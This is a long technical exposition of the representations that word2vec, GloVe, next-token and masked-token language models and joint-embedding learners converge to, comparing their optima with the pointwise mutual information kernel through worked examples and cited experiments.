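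Taking the dot product of two word vectors then treats every negative eigenvalue as if it were positive. In the blurred world of seasons, the PMI is 0.47 for a season with itself, −0.04 for neighbours and −0.73 for opposites. The dot products would be 0.73, 0.04 and −0.47. The order is the same, but the larger gap is now between a season and its neighbours instead of between neighbours and opposites.

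In real text, the two kinds of product also reflect different relations between words. Allen and colleagues cite experiments by Asr and colleagues in which the word vectors closest to "house" were those for "mansion", "farmhouse" and "cottage", while the closest context vectors were those for "barn", "residence", "estate" and "kitchen". The word "kitchen" often appears in the same sentence as "house", whereas "mansion" appears in the same kinds of sentence as "house". PMI directly measures only the first relation.

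The PMI claim requires a single set of vectors, and in one test this restriction reduced performance only slightly. Allen and colleagues used least squares to fit 500-dimensional vectors to the PMIs of a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia, replacing missing values with −1. Two sets of vectors had a correlation of 0.791 with human similarity ratings and completed 42.5 per cent of analogies. A single set reached 0.786 and 41.1 per cent.

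### Pairs that never occur

Most pairs of words never occur together, even in a large corpus. *GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) reports that 75 to 95 per cent of the entries in a word co-occurrence table are zero, depending on the vocabulary and the corpus. The estimated PMI of such a pair is minus infinity, which no dot product of finite vectors can equal. Training keeps lowering the pair's dot product, but each further decrease reduces the loss by less. At a dot product of −5, each negative example of the pair adds only 0.007 to the loss.

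The usual fix is positive PMI, which replaces every negative value with zero. Levy and Goldberg defend it by noting that people easily associate "Canada" with "snow" but rarely think of "desert" as not going with it. Replacing only the infinite values would be inconsistent, because two common words that occurred together once would get a negative score, while two that never did would get zero. Replacing all negative values avoids this but loses information, such as the cyclic order of the seasons or, in an example from Levy and Goldberg, the strong negative association between verbs and a preceding "the".

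They also tried subtracting log k before clipping, so that with k = 5 only pairs more than five times as frequent as chance keep a nonzero value. They report that the loss of this table is within 0.0001 per cent of the minimum for k = 1, 5 and 15. The figure for k = 15 cannot be correct for the loss as they define it. The co-occurrence ratio averages 1 over negative pairs, so at most one negative pair in 15 can have a ratio of 15 or more. The others all score zero and add log 2 each to the loss, for a total of at least 9.7 nats per positive pair. A table with −log 15 in every cell would have a loss of only 3.7 nats.

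Clipping is still a useful fix. On WordSim353, a set of word pairs with human ratings of similarity, the clipped table correlated with the ratings at up to 0.687, compared with 0.666 for the best word2vec vectors. But this result is weak evidence about whether word2vec reaches the PMI.

### Fitting a vocabulary into a few hundred dimensions

Levy and Goldberg's derivation lets every score vary independently, which assumes at least as many dimensions as there are words, as *InfiniteWalk* (2020) notes. Levy and Goldberg's own vectors had at most 1,000 dimensions, for a vocabulary of 189,533 words taken from 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia. Some scores therefore have to be wrong, and the loss determines which. A pair that appears often, as a positive or negative example, contributes more terms to the loss, so word2vec fits it more closely. *Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings*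 (2024) expresses this as an approximate least-squares fit to PMI − log k, with a separate weight for each pair.

Levy and Goldberg compared word2vec with truncated singular value decomposition (SVD) of the clipped table. SVD finds the best low-dimensional fit when every cell has equal weight. With k = 1, word2vec's loss was 31 per cent above the minimum at 100 dimensions and 7 per cent above it at 1,000, while SVD's loss was 26 and 24 per cent above it. With k = 15, SVD's loss was about 265 per cent above the minimum and word2vec's was 6 to 8 per cent above it.

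A lower loss did not always mean more useful vectors. SVD did slightly better on word similarity, with a best correlation of 0.735 against 0.716 on the MEN set of rated word pairs. On grammatical analogies, such as "good is to best as smart is to smartest", word2vec was right 62.7 per cent of the time and SVD 44.8 per cent. Levy and Goldberg suspect that word2vec did better because it gives more weight to common word pairs, and grammatical analogies depend on very common words such as "the" and "many".

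GloVe, the method of Pennington and colleagues, chooses the weights explicitly. It fits

w · c + b_w + b_c = log #(w, c)

by least squares, where b_w and b_c are learned biases. The weight of a pair rises with its count up to 100 and then stays constant, and pairs with a count of zero drop out altogether. The log count is the PMI plus a term for the frequency of each word and a constant. The biases could therefore absorb the frequencies and leave the PMI to the dot product, although nothing in the loss forces this division.

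Pennington and colleagues derived GloVe from ratios of co-occurrence probabilities. In a corpus of six billion words, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to occur near "ice" as near "steam", while the ratio was 0.085 for "gas" and 1.36 for "water". The logarithm of such a ratio is the difference between two PMIs, which is 2.19 for "solid". GloVe vectors with 300 dimensions, trained on this corpus, completed 71.7 per cent of analogies correctly, against 69.1 per cent for skip-gram. The results are close even though skip-gram keeps pushing down the scores of unseen word pairs and GloVe ignores those pairs, so the strongly negative part of the PMI table cannot matter much for this test.

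### A model of text in which PMI is a dot product

Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *RAND-WALK*, proposed a model of how text is generated in which word vectors need only a few dimensions. *Understanding Composition of Word Embeddings via Tensor Decomposition* (2019) sets out its assumptions. A "discourse vector" u of length 1 represents the current topic. It drifts slowly from word to word and over time visits all directions equally. The probability that word *a* comes next is proportional to e^(v_a · u), where v_a is that word's vector. The word vectors point in random directions, and their lengths vary within a limit.

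The PMI follows from an average over topics. If u points in a random direction in d dimensions, v_a · u has roughly a normal distribution with variance |v_a|²/d, and the average of e^(v_a · u) is about e^(|v_a|²/2d). Since the word vectors are evenly spread, the sum Z that turns these exponentials into probabilities is nearly the same for every topic. Hence

log P(a) ≈ |v_a|²/2d − log Z.

Two neighbouring words share almost the same topic, so their exponentials multiply and their vectors add:

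log P(a, b) ≈ |v_a + v_b|²/2d − 2 log Z.

Subtracting log P(a) and log P(b) from the joint term leaves

PMI(a, b) ≈ v_a · v_b / d.

This needs only one set of vectors and no added constant. It also explains why the PMI table of a large vocabulary might have low rank, since in this model all associations between words come from a topic with d dimensions.

The assumptions are strong. Arora and colleagues say the most important one is that word vectors are evenly spread, and they report experimental support for it. Allen and colleagues reply that PMIs can't be evenly spread, because no word can make every other word more likely than usual. But that argument concerns a word's full row of PMIs and does not rule out an even spread of the word vectors, which have far fewer entries.

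The objection about repeated words is harder to answer. The model implies that a word's PMI with itself is |v_a|²/d, or 2 log P(a) + 2 log Z, so more common words should have higher PMIs with themselves. But this PMI can't exceed −log P(a), which is lower for more common words. The negative eigenvalues of real PMI tables are also hard to reconcile with the model. The model is therefore better read as an account of how different words associate than as a description of the whole table.

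### The table that a small word2vec learns

Neither result identifies which low-dimensional approximation word2vec finds. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, answered this for a close relative of word2vec. They gave each word a single vector and replaced the loss with an approximation that is accurate for small scores. For a pair with score x, let p be its joint probability P(a, b) and q the probability P(a) P(b) that chance predicts. Up to scale and a constant, the approximate loss is

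(p + q) x²/4 − (p − q) x.

It is lowest at x = 2(p − q)/(p + q). Writing r for the co-occurrence ratio p/q gives the entries of a new table, M*:

M* = 2(r − 1)/(r + 1).

| Co-occurrence ratio r | PMI, log r | M* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (never together) | −∞ | −2 |
| 0.32 (winter, summer) | −1.14 | −1.03 |
| 0.80 (winter, spring) | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 1.64 |
| 69 ("set off") | 4.23 | 1.94 |

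M* is a compressed version of PMI. The two are nearly equal for word pairs that co-occur about as often as chance predicts, but M* always stays between −2 and 2, so it remains finite for pairs that never co-occur, whereas PMI goes to negative infinity.

The factor p + q in this loss still gives errors on frequent pairs more weight. Karkada and colleagues removed this factor by weighting each pair by 1/(p + q), which they compare to word2vec's practice of skipping many occurrences of very common words. The loss then becomes the squared difference between the table of dot products and M*. The best d-dimensional vectors come from the d eigenvectors of M* with the largest eigenvalues, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue.

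The theorem requires those d eigenvalues to be non-negative. In the Wikipedia data, 4,795 of the 10,000 eigenvalues were non-negative, but the vectors had only 200 dimensions. The number of dimensions therefore limits how many patterns a single set of vectors can express long before the non-negativity requirement does.

For the original seasons, M* has an eigenvalue of 1.73 for each of the two patterns that contrast opposite seasons, 0.12 for the alternating pattern and −0.77 for the uniform pattern. Three-dimensional vectors represent the first three patterns and omit the uniform one, which contributes −0.19 to every entry of M*. Their dot products therefore equal the entries of M* plus 0.19.

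#### The order of learning

Karkada and colleagues also solved for the course of training. If the vectors start out very small, each pattern stays near its starting size, grows quickly and then levels off when its variance reaches its eigenvalue λ. The time this takes is about

(1/λ) log (λ/s²),

where s² is the starting variance. Patterns with large eigenvalues therefore appear first. With s² = 0.0001, the two main patterns of the seasons take about 5.6 units of training time and the alternating pattern takes 61. A learner that stopped after 20 units would have the four seasons at the corners of a flat square, as if it had only two dimensions. Stopping early and using fewer dimensions have the same effect in this model.

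The derivation drops some small terms when the starting vectors are random, and Karkada and colleagues only conjecture that a full proof is possible. The order in which patterns emerge also depends on the weights in the loss. In a related model of next-token prediction, *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) describes a weighted squared loss under which all the patterns emerge at the same time.

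#### Experiments on Wikipedia

To check that the simplified model resembles word2vec, Karkada and colleagues trained both on two billion words of English Wikipedia, using the 10,000 most common words and 200 dimensions. They also calculated vectors directly from M*, positive PMI and PMI. The last two columns give the correlation with human ratings of word similarity.

| Vectors | Analogies completed | MEN | WordSim353 |
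|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0% | 0.744 | 0.698 |
| Simplified model, trained | 65.1% | 0.755 | 0.682 |
| Calculated from M* | 66.3% | 0.755 | 0.683 |
| Calculated from positive PMI | 50.6% | 0.740 | 0.690 |
| Calculated from PMI | 8.4% | 0.448 | 0.221 |

The vectors from PMI do badly because a least-squares fit uses most of its capacity to match the very negative values of rare pairs. M* and positive PMI both avoid this. They perform nearly the same on the similarity ratings, and M* is clearly better only on the analogies.

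The directions in the learned space are better evidence. The three strongest directions in word2vec and in the simplified model had the same themes (personal names, government and geography), and weaker directions also matched after some reordering. Positive PMI matched less well. By the hundredth direction, no method produced a recognizable theme.

Karkada and colleagues examined differences such as "went" minus "going", which should be similar across verbs if the vectors encode tense consistently. Most of what these differences had in common came from a few strong patterns. As the number of dimensions grew, the shared part at first stood out more clearly, then became harder to separate from noise. Adding dimensions makes the vectors fit the full table more closely, but it does not always make them represent meaning better.

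Under these results, representations still converge, but to a different endpoint. The kernel of a word2vec model of ordinary size is close to the strongest part of M*, which differs a good deal from the PMI kernel for strongly associated pairs. But M* depends only on the co-occurrence ratio, so under bijective observation it would be the same for observations as for events, just as the PMI is. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) uses M* to derive the circles and maps that related words form, and *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) uses it to derive trees of categories, where extra dimensions add finer distinctions.

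### From lookup tables to deep encoders

The target of training carries over to deep encoders most easily. Karkada and colleagues show that their approximation works for any contrastive loss that sums one function of the score over positive pairs and another over negative pairs, using SimCLR's loss as a worked example. In each case, the target depends on the data only through the probabilities of positive and negative pairs.

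The rest of the theory depends on the lookup table, in which training can move the vector for "winter" anywhere without moving the vector for "winner". An image encoder calculates its vectors from pixels, so changing the vector of one photograph also changes those of similar photographs. This limits the fit in addition to the number of dimensions, and the encoder may be unable to reproduce the top eigenvectors of M*. Karkada and colleagues expect the order of learning to be harder to derive for such inputs, and suggest that the derivation may require data whose features are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

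In the Wikipedia experiment, each word occurred about 170,000 times on average, enough to estimate many of its associations by counting. When a photograph occurs only once, an image encoder has to rely on its resemblance to others, which sharing parameters also makes possible. But which inputs a network treats as similar depends on its architecture, so an image network and a text network could deviate from the same ideal table in different ways.

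A lookup table also gives a word the same vector wherever it occurs. "Spring" has one vector for the season, the coil and the source of a stream, and its PMIs with other words combine co-occurrences from all three senses. Modern language models calculate a new vector for each occurrence from the surrounding words, so the units they compare are whole contexts, most of which occur only once.

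## Whether next-token and masked-token prediction lead to the same kernel

Huh and colleagues derive the PMI kernel only for contrastive learners, which learn to separate positive pairs from negative ones, but the language models they compare with image encoders learn by prediction. GPT-style models predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word, from the text before it. BERT-style models predict tokens hidden during training, using the text on both sides. PMI appears in the optimum of both prediction tasks, but it relates a context to a token rather than to another context.

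### The best scores of a next-token model

A next-token model turns the context c, which is all the text so far, into a vector h(c). It also stores a vector w_v for each token v in its vocabulary. The dot product h(c) · w_v is the token's score, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

q(v | c) = e^(h(c) · w_v) / Σ e^(h(c) · w_u),

where the sum runs over every token u. The loss is −log q for the token that actually comes next.

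Let p(v | c) be the true probability of the token. The derivative of the average loss with respect to the score of v is q(v | c) − p(v | c), so the loss is lowest when the two probabilities agree for every token. Taking logarithms gives

h(c) · w_v = log p(v | c) + b(c).

As in InfoNCE, the offset b(c) can be any number. Balestriero and LeCun state this optimum in their Proposition 4. They assume that every token has some chance of following every context and that the vectors have enough dimensions. Since the PMI of c and v is log p(v | c) − log p(v), the optimum is also

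h(c) · w_v = PMI(c, v) + log p(v) + b(c).

The InfoNCE optimum has no log p(v) term because common items appear more often among its negatives. The softmax includes every token once, so the scores have to reflect how common each token is. A learned bias for each token could absorb log p(v), leaving the dot product to represent the PMI.

Next-token scores and PMIs can rank the same words in opposite orders, as in a language with only the words "cup", "coffee" and "tea". After "coffee" or "tea", the next word is "cup" 60 per cent of the time and each of the two drinks 20 per cent. After "cup", it is "cup" again 40 per cent of the time and each drink 30 per cent. Overall, half of all words are "cup" and a quarter are each drink. After "cup", a next-token model should therefore score "cup" above "coffee" by log (0.40/0.30), or 0.29. But the PMI with "cup" is −0.22 for "cup" and 0.18 for "coffee",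 because "cup" is less common after "cup" than it is overall, while "coffee" is more common.

The optimum describes a table with a row for each context and a column for each token. The PMI kernel of Huh and colleagues compares two observations of the same kind, such as two captions. A language model takes each caption as a context, and its loss never includes the dot product of two context embeddings.

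### Why the loss leaves the kernel open

A next-token model can stretch one set of vectors and shrink the other, just as word2vec can. If we multiply every context vector by any invertible matrix G and every token vector by the inverse of G's transpose, the dot products between contexts and tokens stay the same, and so do the probabilities and the loss. But the dot products between contexts usually change.

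The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. For two contexts with vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), it is 0. Doubling the first coordinate of every context vector gives (2, 1) and (2, −1), whose cosine is 0.6. Halving the first coordinate of every token vector then restores all the scores.

The same stretch can change which contexts are neighbours. A third context at (−0.5, 1) has a cosine of 0.32 with (1, 1), so it starts out closer to (1, 1) than the context at a right angle is. After the stretch its cosine is −0.32, and the context that began at a right angle is closer. Two models could therefore assign the same probability to every possible text and still have a low mutual nearest-neighbour score.

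A contrastive learner with one shared encoder doesn't have this freedom. It uses the same vectors on both sides of its dot products, so only a rotation or reflection leaves every score unchanged, and neither affects the kernel.

### What all optimal models share

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that if two such models give the same probabilities and have the same number of dimensions, their context vectors can differ only by an invertible linear map.

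The proof compares the scores of two tokens, u and v, after the same context. Subtracting one score from the other cancels the offset. If primes mark the second model, equal probabilities imply

(w′_u − w′_v) · h′(c) = (w_u − w_v) · h(c).

With M dimensions, M pairs of tokens give M linear equations for h′(c). The equations have exactly one solution if the M differences between paired token vectors are linearly independent, which Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. This takes at least M + 1 tokens, which real vocabularies easily provide. The same token pairs work for every context, so a single matrix converts all of one model's context vectors into the other's.

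Roeder and colleagues trained two word-prediction networks with two-dimensional vectors on the same large text collection. A linear map fitted after training brought one set of vectors close to the other. They report that this kind of agreement improves with more data, larger networks and further training. Their theorem covers BERT, GPT-2, GPT-3 and some contrastive models.

This is a convergence theorem that doesn't need the smoothness condition of the PMI claim. It also extends across media in the idealized world. If observation is bijective, the probability of the next photograph after a series of photographs equals that of the next word after the matching words. Optimal predictors for the two media would then have the same table of probabilities, so their context vectors would match up to a linear map. But Huh and colleagues count two representations as the same only if their kernels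 match, and matching up to a linear map does not guarantee that.

### Occurring together and predicting the same things

Two things have first-order similarity if they tend to occur together, like coffee and a cup. They have second-order similarity if they tend to occur in the same surroundings, like coffee and tea. Texts may rarely mention both drinks together, but either could complete "she poured herself some".

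PMI directly measures only first-order similarity, such as the link between "house" and "kitchen".

Next-token prediction imposes second-order similarity on contexts in at least one case. If two contexts have the same next-token distribution, the equations in Roeder and colleagues' proof have the same solution for both, so under the diversity condition the contexts must have the same vector. No invertible map can separate identical vectors, so this holds for every optimal model, even though the rest of the kernel is open.

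In the three-word language, "coffee" and "tea" lead to the same predictions. With a window of one step, the PMI kernel treats them very differently:

| Pair | Ratio to chance | PMI |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee with coffee, or tea with tea | 1.87 | 0.62 |
| Cup with cup | 1.20 | 0.18 |
| Either drink with cup | 0.80 | −0.22 |
| Coffee with tea | 0.53 | −0.63 |

Adding a large enough constant makes this kernel positive semi-definite, so a contrastive learner can reach it exactly. The squared distance between its vectors for "coffee" and "tea" is 2.51, compared with 1.25 between either drink and "cup". In a next-token model that meets the diversity condition, the distance between the two drinks is zero, so the next-token loss rules out the PMI kernel in this language.

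This matters for comparisons across media. Suppose a contrastive image encoder is trained on photographs of the same three things in the same order. It will place coffee and tea farthest apart, while the next-token model will give them the same vector, even though both networks are optimal and learned from the same statistics. Two predictive models could still learn the same kernel, as could two contrastive ones, but a shared world would not be enough to make a predictive model's kernel match a contrastive model's.

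Balestriero and LeCun describe a similar effect less exactly. They suggest that contexts with the same next token act as implicit positive pairs because they gather around that token's vector. Two descriptions of the same scene might share few continuations, and a common word such as "the" can follow descriptions of unrelated scenes. They also note that a prefix and its continuation share an author's wording and style because both come from the same document. They expected this to weaken agreement with image encoders, and their training experiments support that expectation, but they present the link to their theorems as a heuristic.

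Another limitation of the final context vector is that it only has to predict one token. In the exclusive-or sequences, where each digit is 1 if the previous two differ and 0 if they match, both 00 and 11 come before a 0. The next-token loss does not require their final vectors to differ, even though the first sequence continues 000 and the second 011. To predict the later digits correctly, a transformer has to keep that difference in its earlier layers or recompute it from the input.

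Across all positions, though, next-token prediction captures more than the PMI kernel. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole text, so an optimal model contains the full joint distribution. It would learn the exclusive-or rule, which no table of pairwise statistics contains. But that knowledge is in the whole network, and a kernel computed from the final vectors shows only part of it.

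### How training might choose a kernel

All stretched versions of a model have the same loss, but training may still favour some over others. Training often includes weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the parameters. Suppose this penalty applied equally to the context and token vectors. If the contexts and tokens in the earlier example both had the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), their squared lengths would add up to 8. After the stretch, the contexts would contribute 10 and the tokens 2.5, for a total of 12.5. The penalty would therefore push training towards the unstretched version.

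The same holds for any table of scores. The singular value decomposition splits the table into patterns, and each singular value is the strength of one pattern. The smallest vectors that produce the table divide each strength equally between contexts and tokens, so each set of vectors gets the square root of each singular value. Only rotations and reflections remain free, and they don't change the kernel between contexts, so the table fixes it.

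Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, describe the table this leads to when some tokens never follow a given context. The best score for such a token is minus infinity, so training keeps widening the gap between the scores of tokens that occur and those that don't. The differences among tokens that do occur stay finite, so the growing gap eventually dominates the geometry.

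The resulting table is close to the centred support matrix. The support matrix has a 1 where a token ever follows a context and a 0 where it never does, and centring subtracts each context's average from its entries. With ten tokens, a context that only two of them ever follow has entries of 0.8 for those two and −0.2 for the other eight. Zhao and Thrampoulidis build on earlier work that proved this approximation in symmetric cases, with experiments supporting it more widely.

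The table does not record how often an allowed token occurs. Suppose that "a pot of" leads to "tea" 90 per cent of the time and "coffee" 10 per cent, while "a mug of" has the reverse proportions. Both contexts allow the same two tokens, so they have identical entries in the centred support matrix, but their PMIs with "tea" differ by log 9, or 2.20. This limit is a second-order kernel that retains less information than PMI.

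Zhao and Thrampoulidis illustrated the patterns with sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". The strongest pattern separated animals from plants, and the next separated mammals from other animals. Their larger tests used 1,000 tokens and 10,000 short contexts from children's stories or Wikipedia. Single patterns were often hard to interpret, but combinations of five to seven picked out groups such as past-tense verbs, names and months. Contexts such as "want to" and "have to" matched a group of infinitive verbs, the kind of word that follows them.

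The theory assumes that each context has its own freely adjustable vector, that there are at least as many dimensions as tokens, and that training continues indefinitely with a vanishing penalty. A real transformer computes the vectors of related contexts with the same weights, and weight decay applies to those weights, not directly to the vectors. The assumption of free vectors is especially doubtful for long contexts. Most of them occur only once, followed by a single token, so the theory would group them by that token alone. The experiments show that predictions shape the geometry of contexts, but not that large language models reach this limit.

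### Too few dimensions for the predictions

An exact optimum also requires enough dimensions. In *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) write the true log p(v | c) as a table with a row for each context. As with contrastive learners, d-dimensional vectors give a score table of rank at most d, and the row offsets change the rank by at most 1. If the true table's rank exceeds d + 1, the model must give the wrong probabilities for at least one context, however powerful the network that computes h(c).

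Subtracting log p(v) from every row also changes the rank by at most 1, so the table of PMIs between contexts and tokens is about as hard to fit as the table of log probabilities.

Yang and colleagues argue, but do not prove, that the rank is high in natural language. They point out that "north" often comes before "Korea" in international news but rarely in a textbook on American history. If every such dependence on context were a combination of a few hundred basic patterns, linguists might expect to recognize them, but no known set of concepts fits. The models of the time had a few hundred dimensions, whereas the rank could be as high as the vocabulary size, around 100,000.

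To remove the limit, they averaged several softmax distributions for each context. On Penn Treebank, a standard set of news text, this lowered perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer parameters. The improvement is consistent with a rank limit, but averaging may also help in other ways. Models with several thousand dimensions have a higher rank limit, but they still have far fewer dimensions than tokens.

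The limit on rank also weakens the convergence result. Roeder and colleagues' theorem applies only if two models give the same probabilities. Perfectly trained models all give the true probabilities when their rank is unlimited, but when it is limited, training has to find the best approximation. Because the set of low-rank tables isn't convex, two runs can reach different approximations, and their context vectors then need not match, even up to a linear map.

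### Masked-token prediction

BERT's training procedure selects 15 per cent of the tokens in a text for prediction. It replaces 80 per cent of these with a mask symbol and 10 per cent with a random word, and leaves the remaining 10 per cent unchanged. The network reads the altered text and predicts the original tokens at the selected positions. If c now stands for the altered text, the derivation is the same as before:

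h(c) · w_v = PMI(c, v) + log p(v) + b(c).

Kong, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2019) present this task as a form of InfoNCE in *A Mutual Information Maximization Perspective of Language Representation Learning*. The masked text is the anchor, the hidden word is the positive, and the whole vocabulary supplies the candidates. They also describe skip-gram and XLNet, which predicts words in random orders, as forms of InfoNCE. In their account, BERT differs from skip-gram mainly in encoding the context with a transformer instead of looking up a single word.

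Next-token and masked-token prediction match InfoNCE exactly only if the negatives are uniformly distributed, as Kong and colleagues note. The best score is then log p(v | c) plus an offset, which still includes the log p(v) term that pointwise mutual information subtracts. Kong and colleagues argue that these tasks maximize a lower bound on the mutual information between parts of a text. This interpretation also doesn't determine the kernel, because the bound is the same for every stretched version of a model.

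Kong and colleagues also designed a task that is closer to the PMI claim. A single transformer separately encodes a sentence with a short phrase missing and the phrase, and learns to distinguish the true phrase from phrases in other sentences. Because the encoder is shared, it can't freely stretch the representations on one side and shrink those on the other. If those other phrases are sampled according to how often they occur, the best score is the PMI of sentence and phrase plus an offset. Adding this task to a version of masked prediction improved results, particularly on question answering and on judging whether sentences are grammatical. However, the scores still link a sentence to a phrase rather than to another full sentence.

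#### What the text on the right changes

In the three-word language, a next-token model makes the same predictions after every context that ends in "coffee", giving "cup" a probability of 60 per cent. A masked model also uses the word after the hidden one. The probability that the hidden word is "cup" rises to 69 per cent if the following word is "coffee" and falls to 50 per cent if it is "cup", so these two contexts must have different vectors in a masked model. Replacing the "coffee" on the left with "tea" changes none of the predictions, so the two words remain interchangeable as context.

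Masked prediction uses context from both sides of a word, as the co-occurrence window does. But the encoder also receives the position of each word, so unlike a symmetric table of word pairs, it can distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog".

A larger difference is that BERT's loss mostly covers masked positions, whereas researchers usually compare representations of complete sentences, with nothing masked. The loss includes an unmasked position only if its token was selected for prediction and then either left unchanged or replaced by a random word.

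Bayes' rule gives the best prediction there. If the vocabulary has V tokens and random replacements are uniform, the odds that a visible word is the original are V + 1 times the odds given by the surrounding text alone. If V is 30,000 and the surrounding text gives the word a probability of 0.1 per cent, seeing the word raises that to about 97 per cent. A visible "coffee" and a visible "tea" in the same sentence therefore need different final vectors, whereas a mask in that place gives a single vector for whatever could fill it. The kernel of a masked model depends on which of these vectors a researcher compares.

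### Earlier layers and tests against PMI

All these optima concern the vector that enters the final softmax. Huh and colleagues compare representations from many layers and report the best match. That match often comes from an earlier layer, whose representations the loss does not directly determine.

Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, offer an explanation of the earlier layers. They generated artificial languages from hidden trees of rules. Pairs of languages shared the upper, more abstract levels of the tree but had different words and lower-level rules. For these languages, the best next-token predictor first works up the tree, calculating the probable values of the hidden variables, then works down to the next word. Assuming that successive layers store the results of successive steps, Doshi and colleagues predicted that the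 representations of a sentence and its translation would be most similar in the middle layers, where the network would represent the shared variables.

Eight-layer transformers trained on these languages roughly matched the prediction, even when a separate network was trained on each language. Doshi and colleagues distinguish this similarity of neighbourhoods from alignment, in which both languages use the same directions for the same information. The result makes it plausible that next-token models share neighbours without reaching the PMI kernel. The endpoint in this theory is a set of beliefs about hidden causes, but how the layers store those beliefs is assumed rather than derived from the loss.

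Direct comparisons between a language model's kernel and PMIs from a corpus appear to be rare. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) makes a similar comparison, between the similarities of 5,000 nouns at each layer of language models and similarities derived from word-association responses. It first weights the response counts by positive PMI, but this PMI is between a cue word and a response, not between two words in the training text.

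*On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) applies positive PMI to the words that people and models choose to complete sentences. Every model's resulting similarities correlated strongly with people's, and larger models generally matched people better. This is evidence of second-order similarity in the models' answers, but the comparison does not test the models' internal vectors.

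*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* uses the PMI table in its theory of the shapes that calendar words form. It justifies this by showing that, for weak associations, PMI differs from M*, the table that a simplified word2vec learns, only at third order. The theory's success would support a link between word statistics and the geometry of language models, but not an exact match between the models' kernels and PMI.

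The case for each objective therefore depends on which claim is at issue:

| Claim | Next-token prediction | Masked-token prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The best score is the PMI of context and token, plus log p(token) and an offset | Proved, given enough dimensions; the context is the preceding text | Proved on the same terms; the context is the altered text on both sides |
| Optimal models have the same final context vectors up to a linear map | Proved for equal dimensions and diverse tokens | Proved on the same terms |
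| The loss alone determines the kernel between contexts | False | False |
| Every optimal model has the PMI kernel | False; the three-word language is a counterexample | False; contexts with the same predictions share a vector at masked positions |
| Training favours a kernel based on shared predictions | Plausible; the proofs need free context vectors and very many dimensions | Plausible, because the loss has the same form, but less studied |

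## Other theorems and models of what networks converge to

The PMI kernel is the endpoint only for some contrastive learners, and training on next-token prediction can prevent a model from converging to it. In three other accounts, the endpoint is instead the strongest patterns in the co-occurrence distribution, the solution that noisy training tends to reach, or a table of which objects have which attributes.

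### Joint-embedding learners

Balestriero and LeCun's most complete proof for joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) covers those that minimize the squared distance between the two vectors of a positive pair and whiten the vectors to keep them spread out. Whitening gives every coordinate mean 0 and variance 1 and removes correlations between coordinates.

Their Theorem 1 assumes that each observation belongs to only one event, that all media draw their positive pairs of events from one distribution, and that the loss has a single best encoding apart from rotations and reflections. The first two assumptions give photographs and words the same loss, as in the PMI argument. The third then implies that all the learners reach the same encoding up to rotation and reflection, and so the same kernel.

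The harder step is to show that the best encoding is unique. For whitened vectors with k dimensions,

average squared distance = 2k − 2 (c₁ + … + c_k),

where c_j is the correlation between the values of coordinate j for the two members of a positive pair. The learner therefore looks for the k uncorrelated patterns over events that positive pairs preserve best. These are the top eigenvectors of the normalized co-occurrence matrix, whose entries are

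P(a, b) / √(P(a) P(b)),

with each eigenvector's entry for an event divided by the square root of that event's probability. The first eigenvector, with eigenvalue 1, drops out because it gives every event the same coordinate. Each remaining eigenvalue is the correlation of its pattern.

For the four seasons, the eigenvalues are 1, 0.44, 0.44 and 0.20. The pattern that contrasts winter with summer has a correlation of 0.44 because winter is paired with winter 52 per cent of the time and with summer 8 per cent. The pattern that contrasts spring with autumn has the same correlation. The alternating pattern, which contrasts winter and summer with spring and autumn, has a correlation of 0.20.

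The best encoding is unique if the k-th of these correlations is strictly larger than the next. A one-dimensional encoder of the seasons fails this condition, so one learner could separate winter from summer while another, trained equally well on the same data, separates spring from autumn. With two dimensions, every learner places the seasons at the corners of a square.

The theorem shows that a rotation between two encoders exists, but finding it takes some matched examples. Balestriero and LeCun prove that k matched pairs are enough if their vectors point in k independent directions. For the square, matching winter and spring across the two media fixes the rotation, but winter and summer are not enough because their vectors lie on one line, so a reflection could still swap spring with autumn.

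### The same patterns with different weights

The same matrix appears in an earlier theory of contrastive learning. HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, wanted to prove how well a linear classifier would work on learned features. They avoided the common assumption that the two members of a positive pair are independent given their class. Instead they treated altered copies of images as points in a graph and linked copies that form positive pairs. Their loss finds the main eigenvectors of this graph:

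−2 × (average of f(a) · f(b) over positive pairs) + (average of (f(a) · f(b))² over negative pairs).

For one pair with score g, the part of the loss that depends on g is −2 P(a, b) g + P(a) P(b) g². It is lowest at g = P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)), which is PMI without the logarithm. An encoder with too few dimensions to match this ratio for every pair keeps the patterns with the largest eigenvalues and multiplies each by the square root of its eigenvalue. Whitened JEPAs keep the same patterns, apart from the constant one, but give them all equal weight.

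Winter's similarities to the other seasons show the differences. The last column gives the centred kernel alignment between each full kernel and the PMI kernel.

| Endpoint | Winter with itself | With spring | With summer | Alignment with PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMI kernel | 0.73 | −0.22 | −1.14 | 1 |
| Spectral contrastive loss, four dimensions | 2.08 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.96 |
| Whitened JEPA, two dimensions | 2 | 0 | −2 | 1.00 |
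| Whitened JEPA, three dimensions | 3 | −1 | −1 | 0.82 |

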